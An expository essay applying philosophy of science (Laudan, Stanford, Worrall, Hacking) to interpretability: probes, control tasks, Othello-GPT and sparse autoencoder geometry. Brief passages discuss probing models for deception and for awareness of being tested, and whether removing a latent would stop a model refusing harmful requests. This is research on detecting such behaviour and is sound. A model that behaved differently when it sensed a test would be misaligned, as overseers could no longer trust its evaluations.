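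In one respect a network is easier to deal with than an emerald, because a researcher can observe today how it handles text it was not trained on. To find out whether a latent tracks sadness or only sadness in English, they can run French condolences through the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that interpretability has to explain how a network generalises to new inputs. If they are right, a category is the network's own when the network extends it to new cases, whether or not English has an entrenched word for it.

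### Success and the record of abandoned theories

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, and that the things these theories describe probably exist. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of twelve theories that had once been successful although their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes caloric, the ether and humoral medicine. He guessed that for every successful theory whose terms still seem to refer to something, there were half a dozen whose terms do not. The pessimistic induction is the inference from this record that present theories are probably false too.

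Laudan also argued that theories about real things can do badly for a long time. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the atomic theory because it was so unsuccessful, and the theory of moving continents failed for about thirty years before geologists adopted a heavily modified version of it.

A dictionary of latents can succeed in several ways, such as low reconstruction error, high automated interpretability scores and steering that works. If Laudan is right, none of these by itself shows that the network computes with those latents. A poor score doesn't show that a feature is unreal, either.

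One reply is that Laudan counted the wrong sort of success. According to *The Machine Scientists*, a paper on early mechanical theories of the body, the philosopher Juha Saatsi objected that a theory can explain anything after the fact, and that realists should count only successful predictions. That standard appears to remove humoral medicine from Laudan's list. The objection is a little unfair to Laudan, whose account of success included confirmed predictions, but he named no correct prediction from humoral medicine. The reply is still useful for interpretability, because a label written after reading a latent's top twenty texts is an explanation after the fact, while a forecast of where the latent will be active in an untested kind of text is a prediction.

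Other critics say that Laudan's examples are unrepresentative, and a prize essay from Oxford Philsoc (2021) reports two of their objections. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that the theory changes on Laudan's list all happened during the first 5% of all scientific work ever done. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 past theories at random from a larger collection and found that scientists still accepted 29, had abandoned 6 and were still debating 5, though his result depends on how he put the collection together. Even if both critics are right about science as a whole, their objections give little reassurance about interpretability, because the field is still young.

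The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the trouble is that scientists fail to think of alternative theories. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, traces mechanics from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and the present. At each step, the evidence that people took to support the current theory supported its successor just as well, but nobody had thought of the successor yet. He infers that there are probably good alternatives to present theories that nobody has thought of either.

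Stanford worries about rival theories that would make different predictions but that nobody has thought of yet. His argument doesn't need rivals that always make the same predictions. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, regards most arguments about that kind of rival as familiar philosophical puzzles in disguise. Newton's physics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, and the sensible response is to make no claim about the drift. Sparse autoencoders allow a similarly harmless choice, since halving a latent's activity and doubling the length of its vector leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged.

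Many philosophers are unmoved by Stanford's argument. Philip Kitcher replied that critics should produce a rival, and then scientists would consider it. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Stanford gives no evidence of likely alternatives to the theories that scientists accept now. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the risk of missing a rival depends on circumstances, including how the scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. Dellsén's version seems the most useful here, and it weakens the case for features, because the idea that networks store sparse features as directions is only a few years old in its current form, and many of the people testing it use variants of the same method. They already have one rival to consider, the smooth curve of moods that an autoencoder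 would chop into separate latents, and it would be surprising if there were no others.

### What survives a change of theory, and what people can use

John Worrall, a British philosopher, proposed in 1989 that realists should believe in the structure of a successful theory and not in the things it describes. His main example is light. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For one of the two polarisations of light, the reflected share is:

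R = [sin(α − β) / sin(α + β)]²

Here α is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and β is the angle between that line and the ray that continues inside. Light that strikes ordinary glass at 45° continues at about 28°, so the glass reflects about 9% of it. Physicists later replaced the ether with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field, but Maxwell's theory yields the same equation. Worrall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, describes the continuity as "one of form or structure, not of content".

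A structural realist about networks would put little trust in any single latent and more in the relations that stay the same when the method changes. Two autoencoders might divide the curve of moods in different places, so that neither one's "sadness" latent has a match in the other. Both could still place wistfulness between despair and contentment. Similarly, Eysenck and Gray chose different personality axes, but both sets gave the same distances between people.

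The mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty with this sort of view in 1928. The claim that the world has a certain structure is nearly empty on its own, because any large enough collection of things has some set of relations with that structure. To avoid this problem, researchers have to specify the relations, such as the distances between activations or the effect of one layer on the next. Even then, the structure may not come from training. Multiplying lists of numbers by a large table of random weights roughly preserves the distances between the lists, so texts that start out similar tend to stay similar even in an untrained network.

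Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, suggests testing whether networks discover real patterns by checking whether networks with different designs converge on them. Culcu also sorted five machine learning papers by the philosophical position they seemed to assume and classed none as structural realist. This is weak evidence about research on features, because only one person coded the papers and all five predate the use of sparse autoencoders on language models.

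The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking based his belief in unseen things on how experimenters use them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists searching for stray quarks on a small ball of niobium. They changed the ball's electric charge by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking decided that anything people can spray is real. He was convinced when experimenters used the known properties of electrons to learn about something else; successful experiments on electrons themselves were not enough.

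Steering resembles what Hacking had in mind but is usually weaker, because adding a vector and watching the output change is an experiment on the feature itself. A closer parallel would be to use a "French text" feature as an instrument, for example by switching it on in an English passage to find out which later parts of the network choose the vocabulary.

People can use something successfully and still be wrong about what it is. Laudan counted effective interventions among the successes of false theories. The Greek drug did make patients vomit phlegm, although an excess of phlegm had not made them ill. Similarly, a steering experiment can show that a direction affects the output even if the direction's label is wrong.

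### More than one correct classification

All of this may seem to assume that there is one correct list of features. The British philosopher John Dupré denied that living things have one correct classification, a view he developed in the 1980s and 1990s and called promiscuous realism. At the time, botanists placed garlic and onions in the lily family with tulips. That grouping is useless to a cook, who separates garlic and onions from tulips, but the cook's distinction is based on equally real properties of the plants. Botanists have since moved garlic and onions to another family, which didn't affect the cook's distinction.

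Williams and colleagues take a similar view of networks. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a single latent often splits into several narrower ones, and no principle identifies the right size. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only for someone who expects a single correct decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron as firing and also as opening and closing ion channels, and neither description makes the other false.

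Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation. This seems to conflict with the view above, but in practice the two positions are closer than they sound. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's own. Two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well would score equally on that measure, even if they shared no latents, so it can't identify one correct list. They also accept that the right level of precision depends on what an explanation is for.

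A pluralist can still reject the humors. A cook's classification has to be good for cooking, and the humoral one was bad for its purpose, choosing treatments. Pluralism also doesn't make conflicting claims compatible. One dictionary may have a single latent for punctuation where another has separate latents for commas and semicolons, and both can be right. But if one analysis implies that removing a certain latent will stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and another implies that it won't, one of them is wrong.

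### How a network differs from a body

Physicians had very poor access to the body they were classifying. Pierre Louis, for example, had to compare two groups of patients who differed in more than their treatment. An interpretability researcher can run the same text through the same network twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute every difference in the output to that change. They can also make comparisons that have no medical equivalent, such as with the same network given random weights or retrained from a different starting point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move any atom at will.

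This removes most errors of measurement, but it doesn't reveal the features. Researchers have to propose features rather than read them off the weights, much as physicists proposed subatomic particles, and their method restricts what they can propose. The analysis can still produce artifacts, even though recording an activation doesn't damage it the way fixatives damaged bacteria.

The other big difference makes human categories much more likely to fit a language model than they were to fit the liver. The Greeks had no good reason to expect the liver to fit their ideas about hot and cold. But a language model learns to predict text written by people who divide the world into French and English, sincere and sarcastic, or guilty and innocent. A network that tracks whether a text is in French will predict the next word better than one that doesn't.

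But it is also more likely to turn up by accident, because a method might recover it mostly from the text rather than from the network. The language model that writes or scores a label has also usually learned from much the same kind of writing as the network under study, so when it labels a latent "about guilt" or gives that label a high score, the result is not the independent evidence that biologists ask for before they accept a new entity.

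### Representing a concept and being organised by it

To judge whether an activation in a language model represents a property such as "melancholic", we can use three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Misrepresentation must also be possible, so that inserting the information into an input that lacks the property makes the network more likely to treat that input as having it.

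A model that has learned from enough medical history could meet all three conditions for "melancholic". Its activations would distinguish melancholic patients from choleric ones in old case notes. Removing that information from the activations would make the model worse at predicting which humor the physician blames. Adding it while the model read a choleric patient's notes would make the model start to predict black bile and a cold, dry constitution. The representation would accurately reflect what physicians wrote, but it would provide no evidence about bodies or about whether the model itself is ever melancholic.

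It also wouldn't show that the four humors organise the model's computation. A model can contain accurate information about the humors without using them to process other text. The humors would organise the computation if, at some layer, the network sorted product reviews, love letters and legal contracts into four classes, and its predictions depended on the class even when the text didn't mention a humor. A researcher would have to look for that in text unrelated to medicine.

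A latent might be active on the word "addition" in school brochures and help the network predict the text that follows, without having anything to do with how the network adds. In Freiesleben's example of a network that represents addition, some part is active whenever the network adds, and removing that part leaves the network unable to do common sums it could do before. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on individual units, mostly in image networks, and concluded that they often respond only weakly to the concepts researchers assign to them and don't play the concept's functional role.

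The distinction matters most for labels such as "deception" and "belief". A representation that tracks who is fooling whom in a novel may or may not affect what the model tells its own users, and researchers can find out only by studying conversations in which the model itself gives false answers. Williams and colleagues describe a similar argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who hold that a state carrying information about whether a sentence is true counts as a belief only if it causes behaviour that fits its content.

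### Five tests

The table below lists five tests of a proposed feature, none of them decisive alone. Mesosomes were artifacts, yet they passed the test of repetition for more than twenty years. Laudan's examples show that theories about real things can also struggle, so a failed test does not always refute a feature. A real feature might fail to reappear because the second autoencoder had too few latents. A feature that also appears in a random network may still be useful for sorting texts, but it is not evidence of anything the network learned.

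| Test | Result that favours structure in the network | Result that favours an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a null model | The same analysis finds nothing comparable in a network with random weights | It finds equally convincing features there |
| Repetition | The feature reappears with new data, other settings and a different method | It appears only with one dataset, setting or method |
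| Intervention | Changing the feature has the effect its label implies, and random changes of the same size do not | There is no such effect, or random changes produce it too |
| Prediction of new cases | The label correctly forecasts activity and behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input | The label fits only inputs like those used to find it |
| Competition with a rival description | The feature predicts more than a rival of equal complexity | A rival that shares none of its categories does as well or better |

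## What does a successful probe show?

Most claims that a network represents something start with a probe. If the probe predicts the researcher's labels well on new examples, the activations contain information about the labelled property. But the network may not use that information, and it may divide things up differently from the researcher. Probes of a network that plays the board game Othello, the most closely studied case, were right about 98% of the time with categories that other researchers soon replaced.

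### How a linear probe works

For each label k, a linear probe has a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. It computes a score for every label from the activation x and converts the scores into probabilities:

sₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants to minimize the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The network stays fixed. The researcher then counts how often the highest-scoring label is correct on examples held back from training. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the activation and the scores, so it can combine properties in ways that a weighted sum can't.

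High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. This is a modest finding, because the network computed the activations from text that already contained the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

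Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested probes for a property that networks did not need for their task. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present tense correctly 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe did equally well on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors (ready-made lists of numbers for each word) that the networks started with. A probe got only 61% on a network of the same design that started from random vectors.

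A common way to check whether a network uses the information a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion leaves the information in place. In small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the first. Suppose, for example, that a network stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that number gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The network fails if its later layers use the first number and is unaffected if they use the second, so neither result shows whether it needs y.

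Jiang then deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained language models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3%. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang deleted only one direction.

### Four temperaments in a system with two traits

Even when a system does use the information that a probe extracts, it may not use the probe's categories. Imagine a program that predicts how people will spend the next month. For each person it stores two numbers between −1 and 1, e for how outgoing they are and n for how easily they become upset, and the two are independent. It then computes:

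Parties attended = 10 + 4e

Nights spent worrying = 5 + 4n

An admirer of Galen labels thousands of people with the four temperaments, using the quadrants that Eysenck matched to them, and trains a linear probe on the stored numbers. It will score close to 100%, because four simple sums are enough:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Sanguine (outgoing, stable) | e − n |
| Choleric (outgoing, easily upset) | e + n |
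| Melancholic (introverted, easily upset) | n − e |
| Phlegmatic (introverted, stable) | −e − n |

A person with e = 0.5 and n = −0.2 scores 0.7, 0.3, −0.7 and −0.3, so the probe correctly outputs "sanguine". The right label always scores highest because only its score is the sum of two positive terms. A probe trained on a finite sample will misclassify only a few people who are close to the border between two labels.

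Yet the program has no types. Here are its predictions for three people:

| | e | n | Temperament | Parties | Nights worrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.05 | 0.6 | Choleric | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| Ben | −0.05 | 0.6 | Melancholic | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | Choleric | 13.6 | 5.4 |

Ann's coming month will be nearly the same as Ben's, though their temperaments differ, and quite different from Cat's, though they share a temperament. The program's predictions don't jump at the border between choleric and melancholic, as they would if it worked with types.

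A rival could draw the borders along the diagonals instead, and sort people by whichever of e, −e, n and −n is largest. A linear probe would score close to 100% on those four types too, even though they group people differently, with the sanguine people split equally between two of the new types. Steering doesn't show which scheme is right either. Adding 0.5 to both of Ben's numbers pushes him in the probe's choleric direction, and the program then predicts 11.8 parties and 9.4 nights of worry, much as one would expect for a choleric.

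### Control tasks and their successors

Hewitt and Liang were worried about a different problem, which is that the probe might do the work itself. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, and asked them to name the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For comparison they invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

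| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorise almost anything. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

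Critics agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the task an odd baseline for a linguistic one.

Control tasks also can't catch the mistake in the temperament example. If we assigned people temperaments at random, a linear probe with only two numbers as input would get about 25% right. The probe for the real temperaments would therefore have a selectivity of about 75 points, which is excellent. Selectivity measures whether the probe could have fit random labels, but it doesn't measure whether another set of labels would have done as well as the temperaments.

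Control tasks remain the textbook remedy, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, but researchers now tend to adapt the control to whatever shortcut worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to success. A probe could succeed just by detecting how far along the reasoning is, so the control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on the questions of a benchmark, calls for comparisons with random labels and with the best classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026),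 on how language models count characters, uses no control tasks but tests its probes only on words that were absent from their training, where memorising words doesn't help.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned the surface comparison into a general scale. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

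Share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to several well-known results, setting the ceiling to 1 where nobody could calculate it. Probes on the language model Llama 2 had predicted the coordinates of places around the world from their names, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation. The spelling of the names alone explains 61%, so the probes covered 70% to 77% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. For places within New York City, spelling explains 33%, and the probes explained 22% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger, so these results are no evidence that the models contain a map of the city. Other probes had identified a user's age, gender, education and social status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that counts short strings of letters and words in the conversation gets 92% to 98%. The floor depends on which simple description the researcher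 picks, and a better one would raise it, so a score just above the floor is weak evidence.

### Othello-GPT: black and white

Othello is good for testing probes because anyone can work out the correct answer. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time even for a version trained without the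 games that start with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual caution that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network. That seems unlikely here, because the same kind of probe got more than 25% of squares wrong when the network had random weights.

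The researchers also adjusted the network's activations bit by bit until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then let the network continue and compared its predicted moves with those that would be legal on the board with that square changed. On average, 0.12 moves per test were wrong, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

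### Mine and yours

The first conclusion has held up well, but the second resulted from the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the same network and relabelled the squares. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes had reached about 75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", and they reached 99.6% with the new ones.

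A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, and needs it to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

Black discs: a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

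White discs: a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding the first pair gives 2c > 0, and adding the second pair gives 2c < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe can combine m with t, so the extra layer in the 2022 probes was probably converting "mine" and "yours" back into black and white.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same jump, from about 75% to 99.5%, and gave a reason to expect it. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players and depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, so it can apply this rule without representing which side is black.

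Editing the board also became simpler. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations, the model got an average of 0.10 moves wrong, against 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also found components that attend only to every other move in the game, some to the current player's moves and some to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that short rules predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The rules describe which squares are mine, yours or empty, which move came last and which discs it flipped. Switching off the neurons for one pattern of discs hurt the model's predictions of moves that depended on that pattern more than its predictions of other moves. The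 effect was incomplete, and the rest of the layer's neurons remain unexplained.

Linear probes can still find the categories mine, yours and empty when the rules of the game change. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on variants of Othello, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the probes worked on all of them. In networks that had learned two games, directions found with one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. When the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares, the directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

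The network may not always rely on its board. Hazineh and colleagues also trained single-layer networks. Linear probes could extract the board from these too, but editing it did not change the predicted moves. In the full network, editing the last two layers also had no effect on them, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onward, the correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may have shortcuts for nearly full boards, although editing the board late in the game still changed its moves as expected.

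Training data also matters. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues infer that a network could have mostly memorised statistics even if board probes on it are near-perfect. They also trained linear probes that separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, but left open whether the network uses that distinction.

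### Squares and colours

For each of the 64 squares the linear probes have three directions, one for each label, which makes 192 in all. Nothing in that list records that "D3 is mine" and "D3 is yours" concern the same square, or that "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" share a label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that does. It learns a list of 52 numbers for each square, r, and a list of two numbers for each label, f. It converts the activation into a table of 52 by 2 numbers, the binding matrix B, which records which label goes with which square. The score for a square s and a label c is:

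Score = rₛᵀ B f_c

This takes fewer learned numbers than separate directions do, because the squares and labels share the same conversion of the activation, which has 512 numbers:

Separate directions: 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304

Factored probe: 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

The linear and factored probes are both right about 99% of the time. Multiplying out the factored probe gives one direction for each square and label, and these closely match the 192 directions found by training linear probes independently. The match is nearly perfect with 64 numbers per square, but at that size the factored probe is only the same list of directions written differently. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the linear probes to the size of the factored probe, accuracy fell to 85%. Redundancy among the 192 directions therefore doesn't fully explain how the factored probe can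 be smaller and about as accurate.

The lists for the squares also reflect the board's layout, which the probe never received. About 60% of the squares whose lists are most similar are true neighbours. Some of this pattern comes from the game itself, because neighbouring squares tend to hold related discs. To measure the game's contribution, the researchers encoded the same positions with random vectors in place of Othello-GPT's activations and trained the factored probe on those. The distance between two squares then explained 24% of the variation in how similar their lists were, compared with 54% for the real network.

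Lee and colleagues edited the board using each description. Both kinds of edit led to almost no wrong moves, even when they changed several squares at once, so the results give no reason to prefer one description over the other. The researchers suggest that single directions may be projections of something more structured, but they decline to claim that the network stores the board in factored form.

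### How the first labels gave themselves away

The 2022 edits provided no evidence that black and white were a poor choice. Within a turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both descriptions predict the same new moves.

The difference in accuracy between the linear and nonlinear probes was a clue that the labels might be the problem. Li and colleagues attributed it to the network, which was reasonable, since a network could store a board in a nonlinear form. Only the relabelling showed that the difference came from the labels. Even the general hypothesis that features are directions would not have been enough to reveal this, because it doesn't specify which labels to try.

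Garg's scale would have been a clearer warning. A classifier that uses only which player placed each disc, and ignores flips, labels 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. A linear probe on Othello-GPT gets only 74%. With "mine" and "yours" as the labels, this baseline is 81%, and the linear probe reaches 99%, covering 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. But the scale would not have ruled out the black and white labels entirely. Garg's nonlinear probe, trained on less data than the original, got 89% with those labels and covered 45% of the gap, which a researcher could easily have taken for partial success.

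There was no such warning before the third description. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" and the edits were already almost perfect. Lee and colleagues looked for squares and colours because they know how a board game works, and they say that using this sort of probe requires knowing in advance what structure to look for.

### Properties without a rulebook

In Othello the moves determine the board, so a perfect probe would score 100% and a score of 75% is clearly bad. For a property like deception, nobody knows the highest score a probe could reach. Suppose a model tracks whether speakers believe what they say, while a researcher labels each statement true or false. Most speakers in most texts believe true things, so a linear probe would predict the labels fairly well, and the researcher would probably blame the remaining errors on noisy labels. The alternating attention in Othello-GPT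 is a more promising kind of clue, because someone who had never heard of the game could notice that a component attends to every other move.

To study whether a model represents being tested, researchers usually average its activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and call the difference the direction for evaluation awareness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to present the same tasks as ordinary use, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the average for different wordings was 0.37.

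The wording also changed the conclusion about model size. In three examples that differed only in how they described ordinary use, the correlation between a model's size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones ranged from −0.82 to 0.94 across four models from one family. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this correlation is positive or negative, and both results fall within Noël's range. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël takes this as a problem with the method, not as evidence that models lack such a representation, and about 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings. The disagreement is a reason to test more than one wording, but unlike the Othello results, it doesn't suggest a better set of labels.

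The evidence for truth probes is stronger, because they transfer to new subjects. Garg rechecked probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained in 2023 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The probes' accuracy on such statements is weak evidence, since a classifier that sees only the wording scores 97% to 99%. But on Spanish–English translations, the classifier fell to 49% while the probes still scored 97%. Something in the activations is therefore common to true statements about numbers and correct translations. It may be truth, or it may be what people usually write, since people usually write true statements on both subjects. To tell which, researchers need to test the probes on statements where the two differ, such as popular misconceptions.

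## Does a sparse autoencoder find its units or impose them?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels, so it can't repeat the mistake of the first Othello probes, whose makers supplied the labels "black" and "white". But researchers do choose its equations, which limit the groups of inputs a latent can pick out and give some ways of dividing the inputs a lower loss than others. Several well-known oddities of the dictionaries it learns follow from these equations, whatever the network is doing.

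### What a single latent can pick out

In the autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues used, latent i is active when eᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, so it is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stores the temperature of water along one direction, with cold at 0, lukewarm at 1 and hot at 2. A latent with its threshold at 1.5 separates hot from the rest, and a latent pointing the other way can separate cold. But no latent can be active on lukewarm alone, because a latent that is active at 1 is also active at 2, or at 0 if it points the other way.

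Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that every type of encoder has a limit of this kind, so choosing an encoder means assuming a geometry. They compared three common types with SpaDE, an encoder of their own:

| Encoder | A latent is active when | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its score is above zero | those on one side of a flat boundary |
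| JumpReLU | its score is above a learned threshold | the same |
| TopK | its score is among the k highest | those that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | the activation is close to the latent's stored point | those that lie far enough apart |

They tested the encoders on clusters of points in a plane, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never got above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE reached 1 on both. TopK had trouble when clusters had different dimensions, from 6 to 126, because it uses the same number of latents, k, for every input and reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

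The choice of encoder also mattered for a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. SpaDE had latents that matched the parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched them less well, even though all the encoders received the same activations. Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend SpaDE for everything, because it can split one concept into needlessly small pieces and it assumes that distance separates concepts.

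*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. A group of latents detects a concept if they are all active on every input in the concept. The group separates the concept if, in addition, they are never all active on any other input in the data. It approximates the concept if the region where they are all active also fits the concept closely in the empty space around the data, where new inputs might fall.

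A single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the region spanned by the concept's members doesn't touch the region spanned by all other inputs. Several latents can do it together if no other input lies inside the concept's region. Lukewarm passes this easier test, since "warmer than cold" and "cooler than hot" are both active only on lukewarm water. "Extreme temperature", meaning cold or hot, fails it because lukewarm lies in between. In one experiment with a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.41, and seven latents together had 0.89. Someone who labels latents one at a time would miss a concept like this cluster, even though the dictionary contains it.

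### Why "snake" might not start with S

The sparsity penalty can distort a dictionary even when every concept has its own direction. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "sand" is (1, 0) and the activation for "snake" is (1, 1). Suppose also that 10 of every 100 words starting with S are "snake". Here are two dictionaries that could describe them:

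| | Intended | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent: encoder, vector | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| "Snake" latent: encoder, vector | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| "Sand" rebuilt | 1 × (1, 0) | 1 × (1, 0) |
| "Snake" rebuilt | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) |
| Penalty for "sand" | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for "snake" | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Penalty for 100 words | 110 | 104.1 |

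Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the absorbing one. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" latent computes 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake", so it does not activate. This gap is only in the dictionary, since the network still represents the first letter of "snake" at full strength.

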